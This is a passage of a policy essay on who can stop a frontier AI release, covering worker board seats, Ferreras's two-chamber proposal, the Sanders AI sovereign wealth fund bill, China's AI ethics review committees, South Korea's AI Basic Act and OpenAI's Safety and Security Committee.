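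### A small effect or a weak institution?

*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) covers several countries and concludes that worker representation has zero or small positive effects on companies and workers. It also finds no effect on national economic outcomes after reforms between the 1960s and the 2010s. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) adds results from Finland, where a 1991 law gave workers a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees. Wages rose slightly and productivity rose by more, even though the Finnish system relies mostly on sharing information and gives workers little formal power.

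The review offers three explanations for such small effects: the laws give workers little authority, workers in these countries already had considerable informal influence, and unions and wage agreements served some of the same purposes. Supporters of worker seats can fairly say that the seats haven't ruined companies, but this is only mildly reassuring about a board that can block decisions, because a board without that power won't do much damage.

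A 2013 French law required large companies to put employees on their boards. Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux (2025), in *Labor empowerment in corporate boards*, found that these directors had limited access to board committees, where boards do much of their detailed work, and no significant effect on company performance. Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke (2025), in *A Seat at the Table*, studied the extension of board seats to companies with more than 1,000 employees from 2015. According to Jäger and Schoefer, their results resemble those from Germany and Finland, although French labour relations are more hostile. An AI company could get round equal seats on its main board by having a committee with no outsiders decide on releases. To prevent this, a law would have to require equal seats on that committee too, as the 1976 Act does for the four-person committee on appointing managers.

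These studies provide less evidence about AI than their number might suggest. They measured wages, jobs, investment, profits and share prices, and none examined whether a board stopped a dangerous product. The workers also had a stake in the company's survival. A member of the public who might suffer from a cyberattack or an engineered virus has no such stake and could reasonably accept a much larger loss to the company for a small reduction in risk.

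It is also hard to tell from the share-price result whether equal seats are good or bad. An outside board that delayed a profitable but dangerous release would probably lower the developer's market value too, even if everyone except investors was better off. The discount does suggest that equal seats can matter to investors even when a casting vote can override them. AI developers depend on investors for enormous sums, so they would probably fight a law requiring equal seats much harder than German companies fought one-third representation.

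### Two chambers instead of one board

In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras (2025) proposes removing the casting vote by giving AI companies two chambers, one for investors and one for workers. The existing board would become the investors' chamber. The two chambers would elect top management together, and each could veto the main strategic decisions. She compares a company run only by shareholders to Britain under a House of Lords with no House of Commons.

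Ferreras argues that people inside AI companies learn about new capabilities and dangers much sooner than officials do, so governments risk either writing clumsy rules that block useful work or letting the companies shape the rules. She thinks protecting whistleblowers isn't enough, because companies can offer departing employees generous payments and have them sign confidentiality agreements. She also argues that a regulator can require seat belts in cars once the uses and dangers of cars are clear, but AI developers keep changing what their systems are for. Somebody with relevant knowledge therefore has to take part in each of those decisions, and she thinks the workers are the best people to do it.

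Unlike on a board with equal seats, a motion needs a majority in each chamber, so a majority of the workers' chamber can block it however many seats the investors have. No chair can cast a tie-breaking vote in the other chamber, whereas on German boards an investor-side chair breaks ties. Ferreras gives this as the reason German workers don't have equal power.

However, each chamber can only block decisions. Workers could refuse to approve a release but couldn't make the investors pay for more safety research, just as the Forest Stewardship Council's environmental members couldn't impose wood tracing on its economic chamber. The default rule also matters, because a release would need both chambers' approval if it counted as a strategic decision, but management could proceed without either if the company treated it as day-to-day business. Ferreras doesn't list the decisions that would need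 approval or explain what would happen if the chambers couldn't agree on a chief executive, a problem that German law solves with the second vote she objects to.

Ferreras wants companies to take account of users and society at large, but she gives neither group a chamber. She relies on workers to raise ethical concerns. That may work when employees worry about the same dangers as the public, but it gives the public no remedy when employees don't share its worries.

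### What if the workers own shares?

An employee whose shares in an AI company are worth several years' salary has much the same reason as an investor to want the next model released quickly, and may also want to keep up with friends at a rival company. A workers' chamber could then end up voting much like the investors' chamber, though with better technical knowledge.

The actions of OpenAI's staff in November 2023 lend this objection some support. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, most employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Loyalty and fear for the company's future may explain the letter as well as money does. But if both chambers had to agree to dismiss a chief executive, a workers' chamber could have protected Altman with an ordinary vote.

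One reply is that a veto over releases can't speed them up. Even if the workers approved every model, the investors and management would still have to approve it, so the company would be no less cautious than before. When workers did see a danger, they could stop the release. This reply is sound for releases, but it doesn't cover the choice of managers, where the workers could block a change that would make the company more careful.

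Another reply is that owning shares doesn't determine how people vote. Ferreras cites an open letter in which current and former AI employees warned that their companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, even though some of them presumably had a financial interest in staying quiet. The signers were unusual, though, and an elected chamber would also represent colleagues who didn't sign.

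A law could also weaken the link between shares and votes by making representatives sell their shares or hand them to an independent trustee, and by letting employees elect representatives by secret ballot. Germany already bars people with a substantial economic interest from the independent seats on coal and steel boards, and the 1976 Act forbids companies to punish worker representatives for what they do on the board, including by holding back their careers. But representatives who own no shares could still depend on the votes of employees who do, and excluding all those employees from the election might leave hardly anyone to vote.

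## What would the American bill for half the board seats do?

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. He wants the public to own half of every large AI company and to have a say on its board, whereas Ferreras's plan gives the public no chamber of its own. The bill would collect the shares as a tax. The idea comes from two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that investors value OpenAI and Anthropic so highly partly because they expect AI to move wealth from workers to shareholders.

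### Who would pay, and how?

The bill covers any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or AI services. AI services means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust every year. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists the huge number of such companies as one of the plan's practical problems. But because the test is revenue, the bill would not cover a developer that had trained a dangerous model but not yet sold much.

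AI companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate it from their AI business. On a plain reading, Google could not keep its AI models and its search advertising in one company.

Companies would give the government new shares. To give it half the company, a company must issue as many shares as it already has. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so that the government owns 100 out of 200. Issuing only 50 would give the government 50 out of 150, or a third. In general, handing over a fraction s of a company with N shares takes sN/(1 − s) new ones. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a think tank's critique of the bill, uses the same 100-share example. An investor with ten of the original shares would go from owning 10% of the company to 5% once the government owned half.

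The company couldn't dilute the government's stake later, because every new share for an investor or employee would require another one for the government. Buybacks could give the government a majority. If the company bought back ten of private investors' 100 shares, they would have 90 votes against the government's 100. A company that underpaid the tax would owe a penalty calculated at 60% instead of 50%. That means at least 150 new shares for every 100 existing ones, which would also give the government a majority.

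### The fund and its commission

The shares would go into a fund worth about $7 trillion at current prices, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year, or a little over $1,000 per American. The fund could not sell shares to raise this money, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), so it would need dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. Because dividends go to all shareholders, a company worth $1 trillion would have to pay out $50 billion a year to cover its part, and it could not then spend that money on computing power or safety research.

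An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury Department, would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint seven commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists that congressional leaders draw up:

| Seat | Who draws up the list |
|---|---|
| Chair | Senate majority leader |
| Vice-chair | Speaker of the House |
| Representative of labour | Senate majority leader |
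| Experience managing a pension fund, endowment or similar fund | Speaker of the House |
| Experience developing, deploying or governing AI | Senate majority leader |
| Experience in privacy and data protection | Speaker of the House |
| Representative of public safety or national security | Senate majority leader |

Commissioners would serve five years. They could not own any part of a covered company, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job at one for five years after leaving. No more than four could belong to the same party. But the minority party's leaders would draw up none of the lists, so a party that held the White House and both chambers of Congress could choose all seven, as long as at least three were not its members.

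The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill doesn't rank these goals.

### How many board seats would the public get?

Sanders has promised the public half the board seats. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he wrote of "an equal representation on each company's board", a phrase he repeated on the Senate floor. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, he called the public's "50% representation" more important than the payments.

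The bill has no rule giving the fund half the board seats. Under the bill, the commission must use the fund's votes to place representatives on each board "in the largest number the Fund's equity interests entitle it to" elect, appoint or designate. Neither the bill nor its official summary, which mentions voting shares, gives a number of seats, so the number would depend on how each company elects its directors.

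Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the candidates with the most votes win unless a company has chosen another rule. Whoever casts more votes than everyone else combined can fill every vacant seat. Suppose all twelve seats on a board are up for election, and the fund and the private shareholders have 100 votes each:

| What happens | Seats for the fund |
|---|---|
| All the private votes go to rival candidates | None, because the vote ties and the sitting directors stay |
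| Owners of ten private shares don't vote | All twelve, by 100 votes to 90 |
| The company lets shareholders pile their votes on a few candidates (cumulative voting) | Six |

The fund could probably win every board seat at a company with many small shareholders, because they often don't vote. The commission's instructions would then seem to require the fund to do so, which goes well beyond equal representation. A tie is more likely at a company with a few large private owners.

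Chancellor McCormick describes a tie in *Coster v. UIP*, a Delaware case in which two people who each owned half of a company deadlocked at two meetings over whom to elect as directors. One asked the court to appoint a custodian to break the deadlock, and the other had the company sell shares to one of its executives. An AI company couldn't break a tie by selling shares, because it would have to give the fund the same number. A custodian appointed by a court might end up with the deciding vote.

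A guarantee of half the seats might not be enough to stop a release. The bill lists no decisions that need the board's approval, so where executives approve releases, six representatives on a board of twelve would need a seventh vote to block one. The fund would have more power over mergers and changes to a company's charter. It could block these alone because they generally need a majority of all the votes.

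### Half of every class of shares

The government would receive half of each class of shares, including those with extra votes, so no founder could keep control of a covered company through such shares alone. Suppose investors own 100 ordinary shares with one vote each, and a founder owns 20 special shares with ten votes each. The founder has 200 votes out of 300. After the tax, the government's fund would have 300 votes out of 600, and the founder's share of the votes would fall from 67% to 33%.

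Some classes of shares exist mainly to elect directors. If a trust owned all ten shares in a class that elected three of a company's five directors, the bill would give the fund ten more. Neither owner could then fill any of the three seats without the other's agreement. Turnout would not break this tie, because the class would have only two owners. Anthropic's trust elects directors through a special class, so the bill could weaken an outside body that already helps choose who runs a frontier developer.

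Some investors also have a contractual right to name a director. New shares wouldn't give the fund the same right, and companies could use such contracts to prevent the fund from filling some seats.

### Whose interests would the representatives serve?

Directors owe their loyalty to the corporation and its ordinary shareholders, as Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* explains. Laster and Zeberkiewicz (2014) cite a 1987 Delaware ruling that directors owe no special duty to the class of shareholders that elected them. Without a change in the law, a public representative who wanted to hold back a profitable model would have to argue that the delay was good for the company, perhaps because it avoided lawsuits.

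A shareholder tried to widen these duties in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a case in the Delaware Court of Chancery. He argued that Meta's directors should do what was best for the whole economy, because most investors own shares in many companies. The court held that directors serve their own company. Even at a public benefit corporation, directors can't ignore shareholders' returns.

The bill overrides these rules for the fund's representatives. Advancing the commission's five goals would count as a proper purpose "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". Nobody could sue a representative, or challenge a board's action, for advancing these goals. American Action Forum reads this as protecting private directors who vote with the representatives. The text doesn't name those directors, but it protects the board's action, and a shareholder who couldn't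 challenge that action would have few grounds to sue the directors who voted for it.

Despite the immunity, a representative who took a bribe or voted without reading the papers could still face a lawsuit. But the goals are so broad that a representative could cite public safety to block a risky release, or financial solvency to approve it, and be protected either way. The bill sets no penalty for a representative who simply goes along with management.

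The bill sets few rules on who can be a representative. Its bans on owning shares and on recent employment apply only to commissioners, so a representative could own stock in the company. The commission might also struggle to replace a representative who performed badly, because Delaware normally requires a majority of the votes to remove a director and the fund would have exactly half. Another clause forbids AI companies from sharing directors or officers with any other kind of entity, which, read literally, rules out a serving union leader. The commission must also report each year on what commissioners do on company boards, although the bill bars commissioners from those boards, so the drafters presumably meant the representatives. Congress could fix all of this with a few amendments.

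### Could the president control the companies?

Under the bill, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down the same wording in the Federal Trade Commission's statute. The Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may dismiss that agency's commissioners at will because they exercise executive power. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026), expects the decision to remove the same protection at other independent agencies.

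The court left some exceptions open. On the same day, it upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. It also accepted that some offices may involve no executive power. Sanders's commission would vote shares, as a public pension fund does, and would not write regulations or prosecute anyone. But it would sit inside the Treasury and use public property to change how companies behave, so it is safer to assume that a president could dismiss its members. Because the bill sets no quorum, a president might dismiss the commissioners who resisted and leave the rest to vote the shares.

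Sanders replied that the commission's decisions "will be accountable to the public, which we do not have right now", according to Roll Call. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, reports Bearer-Friend and Polcz's argument that a share tax passed by Congress would be more transparent and accountable than the administration's own deals with companies. These are good arguments for public control, but they don't show how a board's judgement would be protected from a president who wants a model released before an election.

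Owning shares in the companies could also change what the government wants. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the senator's aims but expect a government with half the shares to favour weak regulation and rapid adoption. They argue that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back action on climate change. Under the bill, the commission is meant to protect solvency, a weaker goal than maximising profit, but annual payments would give every voter a reason to want higher dividends. Nathan Sanders and Schneier would rather tax data centres' energy use and have governments build competing AI models, as Switzerland has with Apertus.

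### Would investors pay for it?

American Action Forum expects government directors to slow innovation and steer contracts to companies with political connections. The requirement to match new shares would also make it expensive to raise money. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $200 billion, and the company raises $10 billion, which increases its value by the same amount. The fund would then own half of $210 billion, or $105 billion, and the new investors would want shares worth the $10 billion they paid. That leaves $95 billion for the older private shareholders, who had $100 billion before, so they would lose 50 cents to the government for every dollar the company raised.

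Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, or to spend less. This could restrain spending on computing power more than any vote by the fund's representatives, though it would also reduce spending on safety research. The bill has rules to stop companies from avoiding the tax by moving abroad, but they wouldn't apply to competitors founded there. Munis (2026) reports in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* that OpenAI's Sam Altman told the senator he supports public equity in AI companies but not a 50% stake.

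The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that the plan violates the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without fair compensation. Sanders argues that the companies built their models on everyone's writing and ideas, and the bill calls the transfer a tax. Courts would probably have to decide whether it is one.

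### Could one owner coordinate rivals?

The fund would own half of OpenAI, half of Anthropic and half of their main American competitors. Federal antitrust law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies. The commission could send different people to each board, but American Action Forum points out that they would all share the same goals and might vote the same way.

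The bill forbids the commission to use its votes in a way that coordinates competitors' conduct or has that effect. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this. The ban covers how the commission uses the fund's shareholder rights, but it's unclear whether it also covers what representatives say and do in board meetings.

A strict reading of the ban might rule out joint delays for safety, because developers compete partly on when they release models. Yet if two developers were about to release equally dangerous models, the obvious response would be to delay both, so that neither lost ground by waiting. An explicit exception for safety decisions would help, provided that the commission had to publish its reasons and couldn't use the exception to protect profits.

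### Golden shares and other government stakes

The US government already owns stakes in more than a dozen companies, by American Action Forum's count. In August 2025 it took about a tenth of Intel without a board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Avi-Yonah describes a May 2026 plan to take $2 billion of stakes in nine quantum-computing companies. Cato Institute (2026) blames such deals, and the muted opposition to them, for opening the way to Sanders's bill.

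U.S. Steel is a closer comparison. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought it in 2025, the administration demanded a golden share that lets the president appoint one director and veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. Avi-Yonah thinks the government needs golden shares in the leading AI companies and criticises Bearer-Friend and Polcz for proposing only limited governance rights.

For controlling releases, a golden share is clearly better than half the ordinary votes. Its terms could require the holder's consent before a company released a model above a set level of capability, so the company couldn't release the model if the holder did nothing. The government wouldn't need to own half the company or win a board election. But U.S. Steel's golden share gives the president the veto, so copying it would make political control more direct. An AI version would need a holder whom neither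 the president nor the company could dismiss, and after *Slaughter* such a position may be hard to create inside the federal government.

### Where the bill stands

The bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed one sponsor and no further action by August. Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in December, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*. HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională* reports that he plans to reintroduce a different bill next year that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

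President Trump has also suggested public stakes in AI companies, telling reporters in June that the American public could become "a partner". When Sanders introduced his bill, the White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or how it would use one.

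## Which laws require a review committee with outside members?

China already requires many organisations that develop AI to submit projects to an ethics committee, which must include members from other organisations. The committee can block a new project or end one under way, and no rule lets management overrule it. But the organisation sets up the committee, and outsiders may hold only one or two of the seats.

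The requirement comes from two sets of Chinese rules. In 2023, ten government bodies issued general rules on ethics reviews in science, which cover research on people and animals as well as AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English version as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). Rules for AI alone followed on 20 March 2026, and the 2023 rules still apply to anything the AI rules don't cover. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *清风物语* (2026), a staff newsletter, reprints the Chinese text of the AI rules, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates it.

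### Who needs a committee?

Under the 2023 rules, companies, universities, hospitals and research institutes that work on life sciences, medicine or AI must set up a committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. Geopolitechs reads the 2026 rules as extending this duty to every organisation that develops AI. However, the 2026 text requires organisations to follow the 2023 article, which contains the sensitive-research condition, so a company with a harmless product could still argue that it doesn't need a committee.

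A leading developer would find that harder to argue. The 2026 rules cover AI research and development that may create ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai probably all do such work.

The committee reviews a project before it starts, so a refusal could prevent a company from training a model at all. This partly answers the worry that a release is only the last of hundreds of decisions. But the rules set no threshold of computing power or capability above which a training run needs approval, and they don't require separate approval from the committee for a public launch.

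The committee's purpose is also broader than safety. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* says, in its introduction to an earlier draft, that committees were to confirm that a technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party. A committee could therefore use its veto against a model that lets people criticise the government, as well as against a dangerous one.

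### Who sits on it?

A committee needs at least seven members, including a chair. It must include specialists in the relevant science, people with backgrounds in fields such as ethics and law, both men and women, and people from other organisations. For AI, the 2026 rules also require experts in the technology, its applications, ethics and law. A meeting needs five members, which SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), a summary for European readers, mistakenly gives as the usual minimum size of a committee.

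Neither set of rules fixes the number of outsiders or reserves seats for users, workers or the public. A company could probably comply with one or two outsiders. An outsider could be a supplier's engineer or a professor whose laboratory the company funds. Members must follow the committee's conflict-of-interest rules, including stepping aside when required, but the committee writes those rules itself.

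The rules don't specify who appoints or removes members either. Since the company has to create the committee, it presumably chooses at least the first members. Terms last up to five years, and members who want another term have a reason to please whoever decides on reappointment, as on Meta's Oversight Board.

The company must also provide its committee with staff, offices and money, and take "effective measures" to let it work independently. But controlling the budget gives the company leverage over the committee, which makes independence harder. Meta's prepaid trust gives its Oversight Board better protection than the Chinese rules require.

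### How many votes does it take to stop a project?

A decision needs the support of at least two thirds of the members present. The 2026 rules don't mention this threshold, so it carries over from 2023. At least five members must attend a full meeting, which gives these results:

| Members present | Votes needed to approve | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
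| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 |

One outsider voting alone against a project can therefore never block it. Two can if only five members attend, but not if six do. Suppose a committee of seven has two outsiders, both of whom oppose a project that all the company's employees support. If both outsiders and three employees attend, the project gets three of five votes and fails. If a fourth employee attends, it gets four of six and passes. A company that expected a close vote would only have to make sure its employees attended.

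Abstaining has the same effect as voting no, because the threshold depends on how many people are present rather than how many vote. This helps an outside member who has doubts but doesn't want to oppose the company openly.

Under a two-thirds rule, outsiders wouldn't need half the seats to have a reliable veto. On a committee of seven, three outsiders voting together could block any project, even with everyone present. With four of eight seats, they could block it even if one of them voted to approve. The rule can thus give a minority the main protection that equal representation is meant to provide, as long as no project can start without approval.

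The Chinese rules meet that condition. A rejection also needs a two-thirds majority, so a three-to-two vote produces no decision. The project then has to wait, because carrying it out without approval is a violation. The rules don't give the chair a casting vote or treat a project as approved when the committee misses its deadline, which is normally 30 days after it accepts the application.

Once a project is running, the rules probably favor the company. The committee must review approved projects at least once a year in most cases, and it can suspend or end them. The rules set no separate voting threshold for suspending or ending a project, so the two-thirds threshold presumably applies to those votes too. Three of seven members could stop a project from starting, but they would need two more votes to shut it down later. Nothing in the rules makes an approval lapse if the follow-up review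 is late or ends in a split vote.

Many projects may never reach a full meeting. If a project carries no more risk than everyday life, two members chosen by the chair can review it. The same procedure covers small changes to an approved plan and follow-up reviews where little has changed. If one of the two reviewers is an outsider, they can send the project to a full meeting by objecting or even by disagreeing with the other reviewer. But the chair doesn't have to choose an outsider, and the other members may not hear about the project until after the decision.

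### Does an outsider have to be present?

The two sets of rules seem to differ on whether an outsider must attend. In 2023 the meeting had to include members from the different categories in the article on membership, one of which is people from other organisations. This most naturally means that an outsider had to attend.

The 2026 rules instead require members from the different categories listed in their article on membership, which are experts in AI technology, applications, ethics and law. Company employees could fill all four roles, so a meeting without any outsider would probably be valid.

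A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the same article requires a committee's composition to follow the 2023 rules, so the older categories, including outsiders, would still apply. The word "listed" makes this the weaker reading, because the 2026 article refers to the older categories without listing them. The general clause that fills gaps with the 2023 rules adds little support, because the 2026 rules already specify who must attend.

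Whether a valid meeting needs an outsider could matter more than an outsider's single vote. If it does, a committee's only outsider could hold up a project by staying away, although members have a duty to attend and the company could look for a replacement. If it doesn't, five employees on a committee of seven could meet without the two outsiders and approve a project by four votes to one. Officials could settle the question with one sentence requiring an outsider at every meeting.

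### One project from start to finish

Some projects also need approval from a panel of experts that the government organises. The 2026 list has three kinds:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

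Suppose a private company wants to build an AI system that decides without human approval when to shut down parts of a chemical plant. The project's leader first sends the committee a plan that covers the algorithms, where the data comes from, how the company will test the system and who will use it. The application must also include a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow ethical rules.

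The committee then has 30 days to approve the project, send it back for changes or reject it, though it can take longer over a complicated case. In the Chinese text published by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the committee reviews a returned project again after the company makes the changes, so any outside members would get a second vote. Geopolitechs translates this option as approval after modification.

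The members have to consider human wellbeing, fairness, transparency, privacy, whether people can control and trust the system, and whether someone can trace responsibility for it. For the chemical plant, they would probably ask whether the system copes with extreme conditions and whether operators can step in. They can invite advisers who have no direct interest in the project, but the advisers can't vote.

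If the committee says no, the company has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the committee finds the grounds sufficient, it makes a new decision within seven working days. The rules don't provide for an appeal to a higher body.

If the committee approves, the company applies for the expert review to the provincial authority, or to a ministry if the central government owns the company. The panel has at least five leading scientists in the field, as well as experts in areas such as ethics and law, and nobody from the company's committee may take part. It checks whether the committee followed the rules and judged the risks reasonably. In doing so, it considers the needs of technological development and China's scientific situation, which gives it some room to accept a risk for the sake of national progress.

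At least two thirds of the panel's experts must support its opinion, counting absent experts in the total, so a panel of seven needs five votes. The authority normally replies within 30 days, and the committee then makes the final decision "based on" the opinion. The rules don't say outright that the committee must follow it, but starting a listed project that hasn't passed the expert review is a violation, so in practice the project needs approval from both the experts and the committee.

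The two reviews could take about 60 days together, plus the time between them. The company must then register the plan and the results of both reviews on a national platform within 30 days, and the committee normally has to check on the project every six months. A major change in the project's risks would require new committee and expert reviews. In a public emergency, the committee's review generally has to finish within 36 hours and the whole process within 72.

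The expert panel gives outsiders real power over this project, which the committee's outside members probably don't have. However, the company's own committee decides whether a project is on the list. A committee that wanted to help management could describe the shutdown system as a tool that only advises operators, and the government's experts might never see it.

The list is also a poor fit for some of the most serious risks from frontier AI. A general chatbot may count because it can influence public opinion, but a model built for biology research, whose main danger is that it could help someone make a weapon, doesn't clearly belong to any of the three groups. If it posed a risk to life, it would still need the committee's approval, but not necessarily the panel's.

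### When can a company skip the experts?

A listed project may not need the expert review if it already has to go through another government check that includes ethical requirements. The 2026 rules mention registration, filing and approval for AI-generated or altered media, recommendation algorithms and generative AI services. SESEC says the exemption is meant to reduce the burden on companies that are already regulated.

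The exemption could apply to many public chatbots, since China regulates these as generative AI services. They are also the systems most likely to be on the list for their influence on public opinion. So the expert panel might not review some of the most widely used models. An official would still check them, but without the vote by independent scientists that the expert review requires.

The exemption removes only the expert review, and the company's committee must still approve the project. According to Geopolitechs, companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file their algorithms with the government. Regulators can therefore enforce the rules when a company wants to offer its product to the public, even though the committee has no separate vote on a launch.

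Organisations without a committee, or whose committee can't do the job, can send their projects to an outside service centre. Local authorities and ministries can set up these centres, which must have qualified full-time staff and are supervised by the government. They might be more independent than a committee whose members mostly work for the developer. They could also save a small company from finding seven suitable committee members.

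But the company still commissions the centre, which gives the centre a reason to keep its clients happy. The 2026 rules bar a centre from doing both the first review and the expert review of the same project, so it can't check its own work, but they don't stop a company from trying another centre after a refusal. Centres also have more freedom over procedure than the committees, because the committees' meeting rules are only an optional reference for them.

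Organisations working together on a project may also accept one another's reviews. This avoids duplicate work, but it might let a company rely on a partner with a more agreeable committee.

### Penalties and practice

Violations by companies and their researchers under the 2023 rules include starting a project without approval, going beyond what the committee approved, obtaining approval by fraud and interfering with a review. Both the 2023 and 2026 rules leave the penalties to other laws, and the 2026 rules mention those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The size of a fine therefore depends on whether the company has also broken one of those laws.

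Committee members in China can face penalties too, for example if they help to falsify documents, do someone a favour or neglect their duties. The threat might make a member read an application more carefully, but it is unclear how often officials would punish someone for an approval that looked reasonable at the time.

Companies are also mainly responsible for investigating violations by their own staff. If the company itself or its leaders are suspected, the government department above it investigates instead. A private company with no such department would answer to the provincial science authority.

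In May 2026 the industry ministry launched a pilot programme in provinces and cities with national AI development zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists the programme's tasks, which include guiding organisations to set up committees, exploring how to build service centres and turning experience from reviews into technical standards. The 2023 rules had been in force for more than two years by then, so the need for guidance suggests many organisations still had no committee or one that did little.

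The public has few ways to find out how well the system works. Each organisation must register its committee's members and charter on the national platform and report on the committee's work by 31 March each year. But the rules don't require organisations to publish individual decisions, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether a committee refused several projects in a year or none. Publishing the number of refusals, even without the companies' names, would show whether committees ever use their veto and would reveal few trade secrets.

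### South Korea leaves the choice to companies

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The National Assembly created it by combining 19 bills, according to *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* (Choi, 2025). Article 28 covers ethics committees, and its title in the text published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) calls them "private-sector self-regulatory" bodies.

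South Korea's AI Framework Act encourages these committees but doesn't require them, according to the introduction to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* likewise describes the Act as giving private committees a legal basis. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) notes that Korean law generally doesn't require companies to have an AI committee, and that management usually leads their AI strategy.

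Article 28 therefore does not require companies to have a review committee, and a company that objects to its rules on membership can avoid them by not forming one. Companies that already want advice are the most likely to form a committee, while the company that most needs an outsider to say no can go without one.

Korean law relies more on duties that apply to the company directly. Operators of "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care, must manage risks, provide for human supervision and keep records of their safety measures (김, 2025, *헬스케어 생성형 인공지능 연구에 대한 기관생명윤리위원회의 역할과 생명윤리법 개정 방향*). A regulator can enforce these duties even if no outsider has a vote inside the company, but the company still decides whether a project goes ahead.

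In the same article, 김 proposes a stronger arrangement for medical AI. The voluntary committees are meant to check compliance with ethical principles, investigate threats to safety and human rights, and supervise how research is done. Korea's medical research ethics committees already do much of this under a separate law. 김 argues that running both would be excessive and that the medical committees should take over in health care, with new powers to examine AI. Among AI companies, only medical developers would then have to deal with a reviewer that has a basis in law.

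김 also warns that a committee with too narrow a remit can do its job correctly and still miss the danger. In an imagined case, a hospital group trains a model to predict heart disease, and a data review board approves the data after confirming that nobody can identify the patients. A researcher later finds that the model gives worse results for people with disabilities and rare diseases, because the data left out severe cases. The managers have already spent too much to abandon the project, so they suppress the finding and release the model, which the board has no authority to prevent.

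## Can outside bodies stop a release at OpenAI or Anthropic?

OpenAI has a committee that can stop a release, while Anthropic has a trust that elects most of the directors who could stop one. Unlike China's ethics committees, neither body exists because of an AI law. OpenAI's committee gets much of its power from an agreement with California's attorney general, and Anthropic's trust gets its power from the company's charter and a trust agreement.

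### How OpenAI approves a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company judges whether a model is safe enough to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone acting for him then decides whether to release the model. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, can overrule that decision.

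The committee started with much less power. When OpenAI announced it in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors leading it (OpenAI, 2024). He left the committee that September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*).

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. California's attorney general, who supervises charities with assets in the state, agreed not to object, on conditions set out in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The memorandum places OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in the foundation, not the company, and lets it require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even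 if "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

If the advisory group found that a new model's hacking ability fell below the level that requires extra safeguards, and Altman approved the launch, the committee could still stop it without having to show that anyone had broken the framework. The committee can therefore decide whether a release is wise, as well as whether staff followed the procedure.

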